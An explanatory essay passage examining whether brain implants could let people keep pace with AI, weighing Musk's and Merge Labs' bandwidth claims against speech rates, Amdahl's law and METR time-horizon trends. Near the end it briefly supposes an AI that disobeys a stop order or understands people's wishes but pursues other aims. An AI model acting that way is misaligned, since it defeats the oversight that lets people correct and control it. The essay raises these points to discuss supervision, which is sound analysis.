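*A general method for assessing brain–computer interface performance and its limitations* (Hill, Häuser and Schalk, 2014) shows how to separate the device's limits from the user's. Four healthy people played a game in which they moved a cursor left and right to catch falling targets. In one version, they steered by shaking a motion-sensitive controller in each hand. In another, shaking the same controllers changed the strength of an artificial noise signal, which then went through the software normally used to process EEG.

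The players and the hand movements were the same in both versions, so any loss came from the software. It lowered the players' maximum rate by about a third, or 21 bits a minute. The experiment shows that an interface can limit people's speed even when their control signal is excellent, but it doesn't measure what the skull removes from the brain signal.

Researchers could test speech decoders in a similar way. Healthy volunteers would describe pictures aloud and correct a transcript to which software had added a decoder's typical delays and errors. The researchers would then gradually remove the delays and errors. If the volunteers stopped getting faster before all of them were gone, the remaining limit would be in the volunteers.

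Testing for a faster inner stream would require people with implants that decode inner speech. They would have to produce their own answers, for instance to unexpected questions, so that the decoder couldn't rely on their responses to something on the screen, and then confirm what they had meant. If someone sustained 30 text bits a second without software choosing the words, Zheng and Meister's ceiling would be wrong. A plateau near 13 bits a second would support it, but only if a test like SONIC in the same person showed that the implant could have carried much more.

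## Would a faster interface let people keep pace with AI?

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued since at least 2018 that people need brain implants to keep up with AI. In an interview that year, which Zheng and Meister quote, he said "We have a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow. He said a fast connection to the brain would make people "symbiotic with AI". Facebook and a newer company, Merge Labs, have pursued similar goals with other technologies.

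### The proposals

Musk explained the idea at more length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said that if an AI communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) a second and a person at only a few bits, even a friendly AI would get bored waiting, and talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". He expected implants to reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) within five years. Neuralink would start with paralysed patients but aim to let them communicate faster than healthy people.

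In June 2026 Musk said that vision already gives people an input rate several orders of magnitude higher than their output rate, and that implants could improve both, according to Jin's *Мозг 2.0* (2026) ("Brain 2.0"). In September he told Chinese state television that human communication peaks at about 100 bits a second, and that any technology that speeds it up will improve the alignment between people and machines, according to 每经网's summary of the interview, *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) ("Betting on human bandwidth for the next decade"). 凤凰网's longer report, *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), adds that Musk admits today's devices are still far from this goal.

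In April 2017 Facebook announced a project to let people type 100 wpm directly from the brain, using optical sensors outside the head to avoid surgery. In July 2021 it stopped developing the headset and turned to wristbands that read muscle signals, which it expected to reach the market sooner. The wristband that Kaifosh and Reardon later described came out of that work.

Merge Labs presented itself in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alex Blania, who runs the identity-verification project World. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Blania says that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

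Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, whereas today's electrodes reach a few millimetres. Ultrasound can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre, but that is much larger than a neuron. Existing ultrasound methods also mostly track blood flow, which lags behind neural activity. The company therefore wants to add proteins to the neurons that would make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The founders haven't said how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, but notes that no current therapy spreads widely enough and that a dose for an adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

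Merge Labs' first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would still require surgery. Blania expects the work to take many years. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI promises "much higher bandwidth" but gives no figure. It also expects AI to work out what users intend from "limited and noisy signals".

The case for such devices as a way to keep pace with AI comes down to three claims:

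1. People's slow output is the main thing holding back their work with computers.
2. A brain interface can raise that output well above the speed of speech.
3. Higher output would keep people relevant, or in control, as AI improves.

### Is human output the bottleneck?

In the 2024 interview, Musk estimated that people communicate at less than one bit a second averaged over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or parts of words) in that time. A token usually carries more than one bit, but the estimate is about right. At 1 bit per character, 86,400 bits make about 17,000 words. Saying that many words takes 108 minutes at a comfortable 160 wpm, and many people talk less than that in a day.

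The average is so low because people spend most of the day not talking. If someone said the same 17,000 words ten times as fast, they would finish in 11 minutes, but their daily average would be the same.

What matters is how much of a task consists of expressing oneself. Suppose someone works with an AI for an hour, typing for 12 minutes and spending the other 48 on thinking, reading and waiting. An infinitely fast channel would save the 12 minutes, so the work would go 60/48 = 1.25 times as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

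speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of time spent on expression, and k is how many times faster the new channel is. Talking is about three times as fast as average typing, so k is about 3 for someone who switches from typing to speech.

| Share of time spent typing | Speed-up from talking instead | Speed-up from an infinitely fast channel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.25 |
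| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 5 |

In the example with 12 minutes of typing, speaking instead would already save eight minutes. No interface could make a task ten times as fast unless people spent at least 90% of the original time expressing their thoughts.

Typing speed limits people who know exactly what to write and have a lot of it to type. For most other work, slow output is a small part of the difficulty of keeping pace with AI, and dictation removes much of that delay without surgery.

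For language, Musk also overstates the gap between fast vision and slow output, because people read silently less than twice as fast as they comfortably talk.

### Can an interface send much more than speech?

EEG interfaces can't let people keep pace with AI at present. A healthy person spelling freely with a flicker speller produces about 9 words per minute, far fewer than by thumb typing or speaking. For sending messages, the speller therefore helps only when the user's hands and voice are both occupied. Even then it may not help, because the user may also need their eyes for the task. For example, a pilot who is steering with both hands while talking to air traffic control can't also stare at a flickering keyboard.

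Adding EEG output to speech would raise the user's total output by about 6% at best, and only if they could compose two messages at once.

Facebook's target of 100 wpm would have been faster than nearly all typists, but not faster than speech. The wristband reaches about a fifth of that target. Merge Labs has not yet shown how fast anyone can communicate with its method.

Implants are faster than EEG, but the best documented speech decoder runs at about a third of normal speaking speed. Neuralink's cursor record rose about 40%, from 8 bits a second in 2024 to 11.3 in October 2026. Reaching a megabit a second by August 2029, as Musk suggested, would require an 88,000-fold increase, or a doubling every two months.

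Musk compared a megabit with typing and speaking, so he must have meant what the user communicates, not raw data. A megabit of raw data would be easy to reach, since the electrodes in earlier implants already delivered more than that. Jiang uses the term "BCI I/O myth" for the assumption that meaningful communication grows in step with the hardware's bandwidth, and cites Neuralink's and Facebook's plans as examples.

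Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he had. They write that he could just as well use a telephone, which was designed to carry speech, because speech already matches the speed of thought. They attribute his belief that electrodes would be faster to what they call the "Musk illusion". A person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if they could do them all at once, but they can only do them one at a time.

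The true limit may be somewhat higher than 10 bits a second. But even 40 bits a second, about three times the rate of a phone call, would be 25,000 times slower than a megabit a second.

### How fast AI writes

AI models write much faster than people talk. Speeds vary with the model and the hardware, but at 100 tokens a second, for example, and three to four characters per token, a model writes about 350 characters a second. That is 4,200 wpm, or 350 text bits a second at 1 bit per character. A company can also run many copies at once.

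| Sender | Text bits a second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable speech | 13 | 1 |
| Person with an ideal interface, if the limit is 40 | 40 | 3 |
| One copy of the model | 350 | 26 |
| 1,000 copies | 350,000 | 26,000 |

An ideal interface would reduce the gap between one person and 1,000 copies of an AI from about 26,000 times to 9,000 times, which is still far too large for the person to keep pace.

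Musk puts AI's speed in terabits a second. It would take nearly three billion copies of an AI model, each writing 350 bits of text a second, to produce one terabit a second. His figure makes sense for raw data moving between machines, but it isn't directly comparable with the few bits a second in a person's speech, which measure the information in the words.

AI is also taking on longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

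A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold each year. A one-off tripling of human output would match about six months of that growth and then fall behind. This comparison is rough, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish it much sooner.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

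### A few words can start days of work

People don't have to match AI word for word, because an AI can do a great deal of work from a few bits of input. Defenders of brain interfaces can make this point in reply, but it also means a faster channel is less necessary.

A 50-word instruction takes 19 seconds to say. If it starts an AI on a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, even an infinitely fast interface would save only those 19 seconds. Giving such instructions without a break for eight hours would start about 1,500 tasks, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Anyone trying this would run out of sensible requests long before the eight hours were up.

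Complicated tasks need longer instructions. A 2,000-word brief takes 12.5 minutes to dictate, and an interface three times as fast would save about eight minutes. That would be useful, but the person would probably have spent much longer deciding what to put in the brief.

In the 2024 interview, Musk said that using one word to convey what would otherwise take ten is a tenfold compression. He also conceded that having to compress an idea may help people work out what is essential, and that a higher data rate would probably make them more verbose. If so, some of the extra bandwidth would carry filler.

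An AI that could infer people's intentions from limited and noisy brain signals, as OpenAI hopes, could also infer them from a short typed request, which contains far less noise. This weakens the argument for a higher-bandwidth interface.

### Matching AI's speed and supervising it

In some activities, people would have to match a machine's speed to take part at all. Zheng and Meister mention StarCraft tournaments, where organisers slow AI programs to a human rate of action before letting them compete with people. They expect that once people no longer drive, engineers will be able to redesign junctions for machines that process thousands of bits a second, and people will have to keep out of the way. An interface that tripled the rate at which people act would still leave them too slow to drive on such roads.

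Speaking speed matters much less when people supervise an AI. By definition, models fail half the tasks at the limit of their time horizon, so someone has to check which ones they failed. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-word report. Reading it at 252 wpm takes eight minutes, thinking about it might take five, and dictating a 50-word reply takes 19 seconds. An interface that transmitted the reply instantly would make the whole job about 2% faster.

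Reading is the harder constraint. Seventeen people would have to read full time to keep up with one copy of a model that writes 4,200 words per minute, so supervisors have to rely on samples, summaries and automatic checks, and decide how far to trust them.

People still have something to contribute to this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff's advantage came from their expertise, and a verdict of "useful" or "not useful" takes only one bit to send. That advantage may shrink as models improve, but a faster interface wouldn't preserve it.

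Controlling an AI doesn't depend much on bandwidth either. An order to stop takes one bit, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time and has the authority to intervene, and if the system obeys.

Musk's remark about boredom has a similar problem. An AI whose goal is to help people can do other work while it waits for them to finish a sentence, and communicating faster won't make an AI without that goal act on what they say. Musk also suggested in the 2024 interview that people might serve as a "source of will", giving AI its purposes. That role needs little bandwidth, because people's basic goals don't change from one second to the next.

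His claim that faster communication would improve alignment is more plausible when an AI fails because it has misunderstood what someone wants, since more detail could help. But the AI can also ask a question that the person can answer in a few words. More detail wouldn't fix an AI that understands what people want but pursues other aims.

Musk also has a political hope, which he describes in Axios' *Elon Musk* as a "democratization of intelligence" that would prevent a monopoly. Wide access to AI might help prevent one, but people can already use AI through an ordinary screen, and a device that requires brain surgery would be harder to distribute.

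### What else a brain interface could offer

The better arguments for brain interfaces concern things that people don't say or type. Jiang lists error signals, attention, emotion and fatigue among the states that a good implant could pick up. These could help people supervise AI. If the implant detected that a user reacted badly to one line of a long plan, the AI could stop and ask about it.

Some of this might not need surgery, because EEG can already detect a typical response when people notice a mistake. The signal is weak, but it doesn't have to carry much information. If mistakes and correct steps are equally common, a detector that is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits per event, which is still more than the AI gets from a user who gives no feedback. The main limitation is that the response depends on people noticing the error, so it can't replace careful reading. The AI would also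 have to treat the signal as a hint, since the user never chose to send it.

Lower delay is another advantage. An implant might detect the decision to stop a robot before the hand reaches the button, saving a fraction of a second. That could prevent an accident, but it makes no difference to someone reviewing a report.

Some ideas, such as a melody or a face, are hard to put into words. Merge Labs wants to reach much more of the brain than the speech and movement areas, which might eventually help people express these ideas. For now, AI offers a simpler method. It can generate eight versions of a face, let the user pick the closest, and then generate eight more like that one. Each pick takes 3 bits. Users may also find it easier to recognise the right face than to imagine it clearly.

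Faster input would help supervisors more than faster output, because they spend so much of their time reading. Musk says he plays podcasts at up to double speed when he is paying attention, which speeds up his input without an implant. Sending information directly into the brain is much harder. Zheng and Meister noted in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, the patients who had them were all still legally blind, and suggested that a computer could instead describe the scene to them in words.

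Jiang doubts that an implant could upload a skill such as playing the piano. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and past experience. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge into the brain. Even if it could, a supervisor would need time to decide whether the AI's work was good.
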